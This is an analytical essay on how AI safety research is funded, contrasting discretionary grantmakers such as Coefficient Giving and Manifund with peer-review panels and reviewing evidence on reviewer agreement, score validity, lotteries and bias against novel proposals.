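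Coefficient Giving's current page, which draws on the essay, compares two hypothetical $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder that wants to do the most good should value them equally. An official who must defend each grant to a legislature will probably prefer the first.

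The page also argues against requiring consensus. When a decision needs the agreement of many people, they tend to settle on something reasonable and lose the most distinctive ideas. Suppose one of four reviewers gives Brandt's proposal a ten and the other three give it a four, for an average of 5.5. A proposal that all four scored a six would rank higher. A single grantmaker who agreed with the reviewer who gave the ten could still fund Brandt, though that reviewer may be wrong. Researchers have tested whether panels reject unusual ideas, but mostly in other sciences.

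Coefficient Giving supports its case with successes that began as unpopular bets. Katharine McCormick paid for the research behind the contraceptive pill when the medical establishment largely avoided it. Open Philanthropy began large-scale support for David Baker's work on protein design in 2017, and Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. These examples show that bold grants can work, but not how often, because the funder picked them after seeing the results. Baker was already a leader in his field, so a panel might have recognised his ability even if it doubted his plan.

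Coefficient Giving admits that many of its bets have not succeeded. Its grants for genetically modifying mosquitoes have advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and many of its scientific projects ended without materially advancing their fields. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to favour safer grants.

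AI safety has examples too. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers were the first to fund Robert Miles's AI safety videos, when other funders doubted the value of such work. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, now a well-known training programme for alignment researchers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* cites MATS as an important grantee that did not look like one at first.

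The argument is weaker when a failed grant can do more than waste money. Research meant to make AI safer could also help developers build more dangerous systems, or give them false confidence in a safeguard. If 22 regrantors can each act alone, one misjudgment is enough to fund a harmful project. Manifund's review of each grant should catch some of these mistakes, and Coefficient Giving asks its staff to consider the worst plausible outcome. Both checks can work without a panel, but only if someone is willing to reject a grant the grantmaker wants to make.

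### Speed and a closer look

Coefficient Giving once took a grant from proposal to approval in three days. Such speed matters most to people without a salary. In October 2023 Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, gave $7,200 to Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, the grant let Long spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Preparing a 15-page proposal for a public agency might have taken much of that time. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

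A grantmaker can also spend longer on each project than a panellist who has many proposals to review. Manifund counts 232 grants in 2025 from the two Coefficient Giving funds that handle most of its work on AI and other catastrophic risks, and 43 grantmaking staff on its AI teams in late 2026. That is between five and six grants per person a year. The comparison is rough, because staff numbers have changed and the figure excludes projects that staff investigated but declined. Still, it suggests that an officer has time to speak to an applicant more than once, while AISI's researchers could hardly have done so for every expression of interest.

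More time helps only if the grantmaker uses it to look for reasons to reject the proposal. A grantmaker who has spent a month getting to know a team may find it harder to turn them down, the bias AISI feared in its Research Sponsors.

### Finding and creating grantees

A single grantmaker can invite people to apply, while a panel can choose only among the proposals it receives. Neel Nanda, for example, invited an application from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and gave it $200,000 through Manifund.

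Funders can also try to create new organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* aims to do this for "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Coefficient Giving lists initiatives it would like to fund and offers from $200,000 for a new team to more than $200 million for a large one. It has also promised $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is setting up.

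This freedom is especially useful in a young field, where an important problem may have nobody working on it. A public agency can encourage new work by issuing a call for proposals, but it normally has to wait and see who applies. The drawback is that a grantmaker who thought of a project may judge it too kindly, so an independent reviewer would be most useful for these grants.

### A track record with a name on it

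Panel members rarely get credit or blame for a particular award. Manifund, by contrast, publishes each regrantor's grants and often the reasons for them, so donors can give more money to regrantors who choose well.

Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, a group that studies how AI models acquire abilities during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023, before it had any other research funding. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, a large new alignment organisation. Manifund treats the grant like an investment in a start-up and calculates that the stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regrantors have given away since 2023.

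The figure measures how much money Timaeus and Resolution attracted, mostly from Coefficient Giving, not whether their research has made AI safer. If Coefficient Giving were wrong about Resolution, its funding would still count as a success in Manifund's calculation. Manifund was also raising money when it published the figure. It acknowledged in an earlier assessment, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, that Timaeus would probably have found other funding. Timaeus says the grant let it start months sooner, which is a smaller but more believable benefit.

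Grantmakers' track records are hard to judge because chance affects them. If a grantmaker makes ten grants that each have a 10% chance of success, the probability that all ten fail is about 35%. Among 22 equally skilled grantmakers, roughly 14 would have at least one success to show donors and eight would have none. A funder that rewarded the 14 would mostly be rewarding luck. Coefficient Giving records forecasts, which helps because staff can test many small predictions, such as whether a team will hire on time, without waiting for a rare success.

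### The $160 million grant to Resolution

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant yet for technical AI safety, $160 million for Resolution, a nonprofit formed the previous month. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving of AISI. The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's £27 million fund and could have paid for over 240 grants of that project's estimated average size.

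Resolution wants to prove mathematical guarantees about alignment, run experiments alongside the theory and use AI to automate part of the work. In the launch post, its founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue many at once and share results between teams.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* is the fullest public account of the decision. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Resolution will receive $108 million without further conditions, while the other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. The money includes a small budget for Resolution to make its own grants, which makes it a discretionary funder too.

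Coefficient Giving has offered much less detail. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The funder does not appear to have published who investigated the grant, what they forecast or whether they consulted outside experts. Manifund found that the grant was still missing from the funder's public database as of November 1.

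There is a good case for deciding this way. Resolution's founders think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years. If so, a year of review would use up much of the time available. Funding the same research directions separately, as a panel could have done, would not have put the researchers in one organisation with shared computing power. Coefficient Giving could also examine Irving's long record in alignment research, and it limited its losses if the organisation failed to grow by making about a third of the money conditional.

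However, those conditions concern hiring and computing, and Resolution could meet them without making progress on alignment. Resolution also says it may instead find evidence of why alignment is hard. Such evidence would be valuable, but it is difficult to hold an organisation to a target when it can count either outcome as a success. If Coefficient Giving misjudged the team, the mistake would cost as much as several complete rounds of the Alignment Project.

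Six weeks was enough time to ask three or four independent experts for written opinions, and their fees would have been small compared with $160 million. Coefficient Giving may have done this privately. If so, publishing even a summary of the opinions would have given outsiders some reason besides the reputations of the people involved to trust the decision.

### Dependence on personal networks

Grantmakers are more likely to fund people they know or people their friends recommend, and some admit that this limits them. FAR.AI received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to distribute, and its *Grantmaking* says it could consider only researchers nominated by established experts because it lacked the capacity to evaluate more. Manifund likewise says that any one grantmaker's networks, location and expertise limit what they can see.

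Many of these networks overlap. Coefficient Giving and several smaller funders grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The writer Venkatesh Rao has known people in this community for almost 20 years without joining it. His *EA Safety* (2026) describes how the community grew from a blog into a set of powerful institutions, now "too big and consequential to safely ignore". A researcher who finds the community's ideas about AI unconvincing may struggle to get an introduction to any of its grantmakers.

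Defenders can reply that personal knowledge is useful evidence. Someone who has worked with Brandt knows whether she finishes projects, which a stranger has to guess from her publications. Ethan Perez, another regrantor who backed Forethought, wrote that its work had opened up new areas for his own research. This makes him well placed to judge its value, but he also benefits when it continues.

Manifund tries to draw on more networks. It looks for regrantors at competing AI companies and has given budgets to some promising people with few connections. It also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each newcomer knows of a few good opportunities that the professional has missed. This is plausible for small grants, but the approach is less helpful to a researcher whom none of the regrantors has met.

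Open calls reach people a grantmaker doesn't already know. The Astralis Foundation normally accepts no unsolicited requests, but in autumn 2026 it ran an open call with Macroscopic for about $10 million of work on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the foundation promised an application that would take under an hour and a final decision within eight weeks. A discretionary funder can therefore be open to strangers without asking them to write a long proposal, though it still has to read their applications as carefully as those from people it knows.

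### One funder's views can shape a field

Coefficient Giving expects to provide over half of the money that Manifund counts for 2026. If its staff decided that a line of research was a dead end, the people working on it would have few other funders to apply to.

An exchange from May 2026 shows how much could depend on who controls the budget. The researcher Dan Braun wrote on the forum LessWrong that funding and career incentives discourage ambitious AI safety research (Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*). Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because it occupied people who could have done something more useful. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse. The field would look very different with Braun as its main funder than with Shlegeris, and no experiment has settled which of them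 is right.

Braun thinks AI safety researchers are too cautious, even though funders with the freedom to take risks already dominate the field. This is awkward for supporters of hits-based giving, although it is only one person's opinion and Braun also blames the job market. Discretion allows grantmakers to take risks, but a cautious officer can also use it to fund low-risk projects from familiar people.

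The funders also share a financial risk. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate the Hugging Face hack, relies on a large grant from Coefficient Giving. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock market listings. Anthropic has since completed its listing, according to Manifund's Austin Chen. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. Chen suspected that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's two main donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have a lot of money tied to AI. Moskovitz is also one of Coefficient Giving's main donors.

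A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that funding might matter less after such a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. Even then, safety organisations would have to lay off staff. Government funders such as NSF and AISI depend less on AI share prices, which is a reason to keep them in the field even if their methods are slower.

Coefficient Giving has tried to separate its policy work from its financial interests. In October 2026 it said that by default it would give the Against Malaria Foundation its shares in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. The rule does not appear to cover investments that its donors made separately. It also cannot increase the variety of opinion among funders, which would require more large funders with different views.

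### Rejections without reasons and slow answers

Discretionary funders often tell unsuccessful applicants very little. Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals, according to Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund used to publish detailed explanations of some grants, and one reader of its April 2023 report welcomed them because AI safety can feel "black boxy" from outside (Long-Term Future Fund). But those reports explained the grants the fund had made, so they were little help to applicants it had rejected.

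Panels do not always explain their decisions either, as the Alignment Project's applicants discovered. And a single grantmaker can be unusually open. Max Harms manages a small fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. When he awarded $48,000 in prizes in September 2026, he wrote in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) that the awards "represent only my single perspective". He explained his choices and named seven prominent researchers he had passed over because he preferred to reward less established people. Few panels would be so direct. But explaining why a prominent researcher did not get a prize is much easier than telling an unknown applicant that you doubt their competence.

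Decisions are also not always as fast as promised. Applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round closed on April 22, and the fund published its recommendations on September 30, more than five months later. The Alignment Project took about as long to announce its grants. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the fund, admitted that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty", delayed decisions and left some recommended applications without funding.

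Lightcone Commons expected to finish its first round around October 23 but had published no results by November 1. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, hopes monthly rounds will cut the average wait to two or three weeks. Coefficient Giving promises decisions within three months in its open calls for training programmes and events. That is quicker than most public agencies but much slower than Coefficient Giving's fastest grants.

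Grantmakers are scarce, and a small team can move quickly on a project it already likes while other applications wait. The three-day grant and the six-week decision on Resolution are therefore weak evidence of how long a stranger like Brandt would wait. A fair comparison with a panel would require a discretionary funder to publish its typical decision time for all applicants, including those it rejects.

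## Whether reviewers agree and whether their scores predict results

Supporters of panels and of single grantmakers both say their method picks better research. Panels are easier to test because reviewers usually give scores. Researchers can check whether different reviewers give the same proposal the same score (reliability) and whether the scores predict the results of the research (predictive validity). Most of the evidence comes from medicine, other sciences and machine learning conferences, so it applies to AI safety grants only by analogy.

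Reviewers can agree on scores that don't predict results. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that choose papers by counting their references. The committees would always agree but would often choose the wrong papers. Similarly, a panel that scored AI safety proposals by the fame of the applicant's university could agree consistently and still often choose the wrong proposals.

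### How much averaging helps

Statisticians often describe agreement between single reviewers with a number, r, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. If r is 1, a proposal gets the same score from every reviewer. If r is 0, the score depends entirely on who reads it. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability, R, of an average of n independent reviews:

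R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the total variance of a single score is 1, differences between proposals contribute r and reviewers' individual errors contribute 1 − r. Averaging n scores with unrelated errors divides the error variance by n and leaves the proposals' contribution unchanged. The proposals' share of the average score's variance is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/n), which rearranges to the formula.

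If r is 0.3, the reliability of two reviews is 0.6 / 1.3, or about 0.46. The table gives the results for other values.

| Number of reviews | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Each extra review raises reliability by less than the one before. If r is 0.3, NSF's cut from three required reviews to two lowers reliability from 0.56 to 0.46. A funder would need seven reviews per proposal to reach 0.75, which researchers commonly call "good".

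Averaging reviewers' scores doesn't remove errors the reviewers share, and the reliability formula counts those errors as agreement. A funder could therefore improve its measured reliability by recruiting only reviewers who prefer proofs to experiments, even if this made its decisions worse.

### How far grant reviewers agree

In an early test, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon (1981) took 25 funded and 25 unfunded NSF proposals from each of three fields (chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics) and repeated NSF's postal review with new reviewers. The Coles concluded that a different but equally qualified group would reverse perhaps 25% to 30% of NSF's decisions. Tossing a coin would have reversed about 50%, since half of the proposals in the sample had been funded, so the reviewers were roughly halfway between perfect agreement and chance.

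Stephen Cole later argued in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations* that reviewers disagree because researchers at the frontier of every science lack consensus, not because reviewers are biased. If he is right, AI safety funders should expect a lot of disagreement, because so little of the field is settled.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree at all on the quality of the applications, either in their scores or in their written comments. Even reviewers who listed similar numbers of strengths and weaknesses gave different scores.

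However, NIH eventually funded all of these applications, so they were probably similar in quality. Two teachers ranking only the best five essays from a class of 100 may disagree completely, even though both could easily tell those five from the worst. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee demonstrated this effect in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 biomedical applications, each scored by three reviewers. Agreement across all 72 was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method, but some estimates for the top-scoring applications alone were zero.

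The experiment by Pier and colleagues therefore suggests that reviewers struggle to choose among good proposals, which is what a funder asks of them once it has a strong shortlist. It does not prove that they cannot tell good proposals from bad ones. Consistent with this, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81% to 82% of cases for poorer applications, but in only 33% to 35% for the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often.

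Discussing proposals in a meeting does not necessarily make different panels agree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement in an earlier experiment with simulated NIH panels, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel was 0.67, but agreement between different panels was −0.05. A nearly unanimous decision by one panel therefore does not mean that another panel would have decided the same way.

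*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, so the 0.3 in the example above is slightly optimistic. The funders averaged about 3.5 to 5 reviews per application, which raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, they would have needed 8 to 14 reviews per application.

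Hesselberg and colleagues estimated that fully correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most disagreement came from how a particular reviewer reacted to a particular application. The researchers expect clearer criteria and more structured review forms to help only slightly more.

Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had predicted that they would agree more. Experts may notice real problems that others miss, and different experts may notice different ones. An AI safety funder that replaced general machine learning professors with alignment researchers might therefore get better-informed reviews but more disagreement among them.

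### What machine learning conferences found

Machine learning researchers have tested their own reviewers on conference papers, and some of those reviewers could plausibly review AI safety proposals. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. According to Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed it. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

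The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, almost exactly what the Spearman-Brown formula gives for averages of three reviewers when individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment at NeurIPS in 2021. Two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If each committee had accepted a share p of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on an expected share of 2p(1 − p). The committees accepted 22.7% on average, so chance alone would have produced disagreement on 35%. They did better than that, but a new committee would still have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

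Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a narrow rejection and a narrow acceptance as consistent, disagreement fell to 16%. In a related survey, even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when ranking the papers they had written together.

Decisions became more arbitrary as the committees became more selective. One committee picked out 29 papers for a talk or special mention and the other picked out 25, about 3% of the total in each case, with only three in common. Some of this disagreement is due to the extra criteria for talks, such as interest to a broad audience. But if the conference had accepted 16% of papers, 63% of the accepted papers would still have changed.

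AISI's first screening for the Alignment Project kept about 13% of applications. If its researchers agreed only about as well as the NeurIPS committees, other readers might have chosen a shortlist that was more than half different. The comparison is rough because NeurIPS reviewers read full papers, while AISI's researchers read short summaries of planned work. Reviewers of a proposal must also guess how the research will turn out, which probably leaves more room for disagreement.

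Recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) applied a statistical model to 36,113 papers from ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of decisions. The disagreement rate showed no clear trend between 2017 and 2025, although submissions grew roughly 24-fold. When Huang checked the model against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it underestimated disagreement at the usual number of reviewers, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

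### Whether scores predict results

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied 137,215 grants NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH gives applications a percentile score, and lower scores are better. Li and Agha compared grants in the same subject and year, and controlled for each applicant's publications, past grants and institution. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1%. Reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

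Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much less favourable conclusion about the scores. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH seldom funded anything worse by then. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If someone picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

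Both findings can be true, because scores can track a real average difference without being much help in predicting which of two strong proposals will do better. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, each extra percentile point went with about ten fewer citations, so a grant scored at 15 would receive nearly 100 fewer than one scored at 5, on average. But citations varied widely from grant to grant, with a standard deviation of 574 across Li and Agha's full dataset. A funder that makes thousands of grants can benefit from a small average advantage, while one that makes 60, as the Alignment Project did, might not notice it.

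The two teams also studied different ranges of scores. Fang and colleagues left out the weaker grants, which removed comparisons that reviewers find easier. This does not fully explain why the teams' results differ, because both found that scores were especially informative at the very top. Grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest.

Both teams could study only funded grants. Their samples left out the worst proposals, which makes the scores look less useful than they may be, and also any excellent proposals that reviewers rejected. Adding the rejected proposals would create a different problem, because funding helps researchers publish. Funded applicants would probably do better even if NIH had picked them at random.

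One unusual case partly avoids this difficulty. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes how US economic stimulus money let NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 grants that had missed its normal cut-off. Researchers compared them with 458 grants that had met it and found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar. This suggests that the proposals just below the cut-off were about as good as those above it, though 165 grants are too few to rule out a modest difference.

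Conferences provide better evidence about rejected work, because researchers usually publish rejected papers elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations for all 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014 and for 680 that it rejected. The correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05 among the accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the rejected ones. The reviewers were apparently better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones, but one paper they rejected received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

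Wang studied 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2017 and 2024, and asked which ones the conference should have accepted with 10% more places. Papers chosen by average score ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than papers chosen by lottery, so the scores of rejected papers still contained useful information. Once Wang adjusted for average score, papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as those chosen by lottery. This is discouraging for the "Golden Ticket" that NSF plans to try, although a reviewer who can use a ticket only once may know something that an ordinary score does not show. Wang could find citations for only about 70% of the papers.

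Citations are also a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer. Researchers may cite a new safety test hundreds of times even if it measures the wrong thing, and may almost never cite an effective monitoring tool that one company uses every day. Even strong evidence that scores predict citations would therefore not show that AI safety panels fund the projects that reduce risk most.

### Drawing lots near the cut-off

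One remedy is partial randomisation, which usually means drawing lots among proposals that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. AISI reserved the right to use it in its Systemic AI Safety Grants. Wang cites an Australian study that estimated how many applications fall into this uncertain group. Researchers simulated the results if different reviewers had scored 2,705 applications, 620 of which had been funded. They found that 59% of the funded projects lost their grants in at least some of the simulations, and only 9% of all the applications won every time.

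In the Alignment Project, for example, the panel could have funded the 30 best of the 101 full proposals and rejected the 25 worst. It could then have filled the remaining 30 places by lottery from the other 46 proposals, giving each a 65% chance of funding.

Many funders use a simpler version, in which they set a minimum standard and draw lots among the proposals that meet it. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand have done this. Fang and colleagues suggest a similar system for NIH, in which reviewers would pick the top 20% of proposals and a draw would decide which of those to fund. This could save reviewers a lot of time, but an outstanding proposal could lose to one that barely passed. Researchers who studied the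 Swiss National Science Foundation proposed limiting the draw to proposals near the funding cut-off, so that the strongest are funded without a draw.

Applicants to the New Zealand lottery scheme favoured random selection by about two to one, according to Wang. In a wider survey, scientists rejected a pure lottery but accepted one held after peer review had removed the weaker proposals. One German funding line held its draw before peer review, so reviewers had fewer applications to read. Researchers associated this with greater representation of women and lower estimated costs, according to the reference list of *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026). This is only an association, and none of these results shows whether lottery winners do better research.

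Wang's results support the objection that a lottery throws away information, since average scores beat a random draw even among rejected papers. But Wang's lottery included every rejected paper, whatever its score. A funder that drew lots only among proposals with nearly equal scores would lose much less information.

A public funder may also find it awkward to tell an applicant that chance decided the outcome. But chance already decides many outcomes through the choice of reviewers, and a lottery makes this visible. An applicant who knows they lost a draw can resubmit the same proposal instead of trying to fix faults it may not have.

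More seriously, a lottery cannot correct an error that all the reviewers share. If they all wrongly dismiss Lena Brandt's experiments on unmonitored language models, her proposal will never reach the draw. A lottery could therefore make a panel less arbitrary near the cut-off without making it more open to unusual ideas. Before drawing lots, an AI safety funder would also have to remove projects that could do serious harm, because a good average score does not show that a project is safe to fund.

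### Testing the scores of AI safety panels

The three funders with the best-documented review processes have not released enough information for outsiders to measure how much their reviewers agree. AISI has not published the Alignment Project panel's scores, NSF keeps its reviews confidential, and Schmidt Sciences has not said whether its reviewers give scores at all. It is unclear whether any AI safety funder has compared reviewers' scores with later results, since a funder could do this privately. Coefficient Giving has checked its staff's forecasts, but these are predictions by the people who recommended the grants, not scores from a panel.

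Measuring agreement would take fairly little work. If a funder released several anonymous scores for each proposal, anyone could estimate r. A funder could also copy NeurIPS and send a random tenth of its applications to a second group of reviewers. For the Alignment Project, that would have meant about 80 expressions of interest, or less than 100,000 words of extra reading. The final stage would be harder to test this way, because a tenth of 101 full proposals is only ten. AISI would probably have to send most of the shortlist to a second panel to learn much.

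Testing whether reviewers' scores predict results would take years. A funder would have to track rejected applicants as well as successful ones, and it would need a better measure of success than citations. It could ask experts who had not seen the original scores to judge the finished research. But if those experts shared the original reviewers' mistaken view of how AI might go wrong, the scores would falsely appear to predict success.

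## Whether panels reject unusual ideas, and what happens when officers overrule them

When reviewers disagree, funding depends partly on luck, but this doesn't put any one kind of research at a disadvantage. Critics of panels also allege a systematic error: given two proposals of equal expected value, a panel will give the more novel or riskier one a lower score. Expected value is the average benefit of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The proposals must be equal in expected value for the comparison to be fair, because many new ideas are bad and a panel should score those lower. This condition makes the claim hard to test, since nobody knows a proposal's expected value when the panel meets, and the finished project reveals only one of the possible outcomes.

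Novelty is also different from risk, as *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) points out. Running a standard safety test on a new kind of AI model would be novel but almost certain to produce a result, while attempting a proof that several good mathematicians have failed to find would be risky but not novel. A panel could treat one of these proposals fairly and the other unfairly.

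### How a panel could undervalue a good idea

Averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes, partly because scoring scales have a maximum. For example, four reviewers might estimate how much good two projects would do, in units that match a ten-point scale. All four put an incremental project at 6. Three put an unusual project at 2, but the fourth thinks it could open up a new field and puts it at 18. The estimates average 6 for both projects, but the fourth reviewer cannot give a score above 10, so the unusual project's average score is only 4.

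| | Estimates | Average estimate | Scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental project | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| Unusual project | 2, 2, 2, 18 | 6 | 2, 2, 2, 10 | 4 |

The reviewers' average estimates for the two projects are equal, but the incremental project wins easily. This is a mistake only if the fourth reviewer's estimate deserves as much weight as the others. If the fourth reviewer is just overexcited, the limit on scores has kept that estimate from having too much influence on the funder's decision.

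Discussion may not help unusual projects. Wang cites research in which negative information from one reviewer disproportionately affected group evaluations. In another study Wang cites, discussion moved about one in ten applications across a likely funding cut-off, more often down than up.

Experts may also see more flaws in work close to their own. A project's benefits are often clear from its summary, while faults in the method may take years of experience to spot. A specialist who notices one more merit than a newcomer but five more faults will give a lower score. This would affect conventional proposals as much as unusual ones, and it matters most when proposals have different kinds of reviewers. If alignment specialists judged Lena Brandt's experiments on unmonitored language models while general machine learning professors judged a rival's proposal, Brandt would be at a disadvantage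 even if the two proposals were equally good.

### A randomised experiment at a medical school

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how a proposal's novelty and an evaluator's closeness to its topic affected scores in a real competition. A US medical school asked for research ideas on a group of hormone-related diseases and offered $2,500 to each of the 12 best. It received 150 proposals, averaging about six pages. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the school, including some who had published on the diseases and some who had no connection to them. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each evaluator, which produced 2,130 scores for likely impact on a ten-point scale. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them.

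Evaluators whose research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest from it. Because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, this is strong evidence that closeness caused the lower scores. The evaluators did not know the applicants' names, so they could not have been punishing a known rival, though they might still have disliked competing ideas.

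To measure novelty, a librarian assigned standard medical keywords to each proposal, and the researchers calculated what share of the possible keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Among the 689 evaluations for which they had enough information about the applicants, the most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for topic, length and the applicant's record. Scores rose with novelty at first, and the lower scores were mainly in the most novel fifth of proposals.

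Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators but could not randomly assign novelty, and they admit that highly novel proposals may really have had a lower expected value. A pair of keywords may be missing from PubMed because nobody has thought of combining the subjects, or because combining them is pointless. The experiment shows that evaluators are harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, but it only suggests that panels treat novel ideas unfairly.

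### Reviewers who know the applicant's work

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li found nearly the opposite effect of closeness at NIH. Reviewers were biased towards projects in their own area but also better informed about them.

In an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good researchers attract more citations, so to separate closeness from quality, Li compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who had more influence than temporary ones. Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by about 3%.

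To separate bias from knowledge, Li needed to measure the quality of rejected applications too. NIH applicants often propose work they have nearly finished, so Li searched for papers on the same subject that the applicants published soon after the review, before a grant could have made much difference. Close reviewers would help good and bad applicants equally if they were only biased, but would help good applicants and hurt bad ones if they were only better informed. Li found evidence that they were both biased and better informed.

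Removing closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). This estimate uses citations to measure quality, which may favor popular subfields. Banning these reviewers would still remove useful knowledge along with the bias.

Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were, had already used their research and could argue for them in a meeting, whereas the medical school's evaluators worked alone with anonymous proposals. Experts may well judge methods severely but loyally support colleagues whose work they value. If so, specialists in an established subfield could be especially hard on an outsider with an unusual idea, because they would notice every fault and have no particular wish to see the applicant succeed.

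### Risk, novelty and what scientists choose themselves

Azoulay and Greenblatt used data on 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015 to study whether researchers who had taken more risks were less likely to win a renewal. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth.

| Measure of risk | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) |
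|---|---|
| Very good or very bad results | 9.5 |
| Work that disrupted earlier research | 11.1 |
| A change of direction by the researcher | 6.9 |
| Work unlike that of others in the field | 4.0 |

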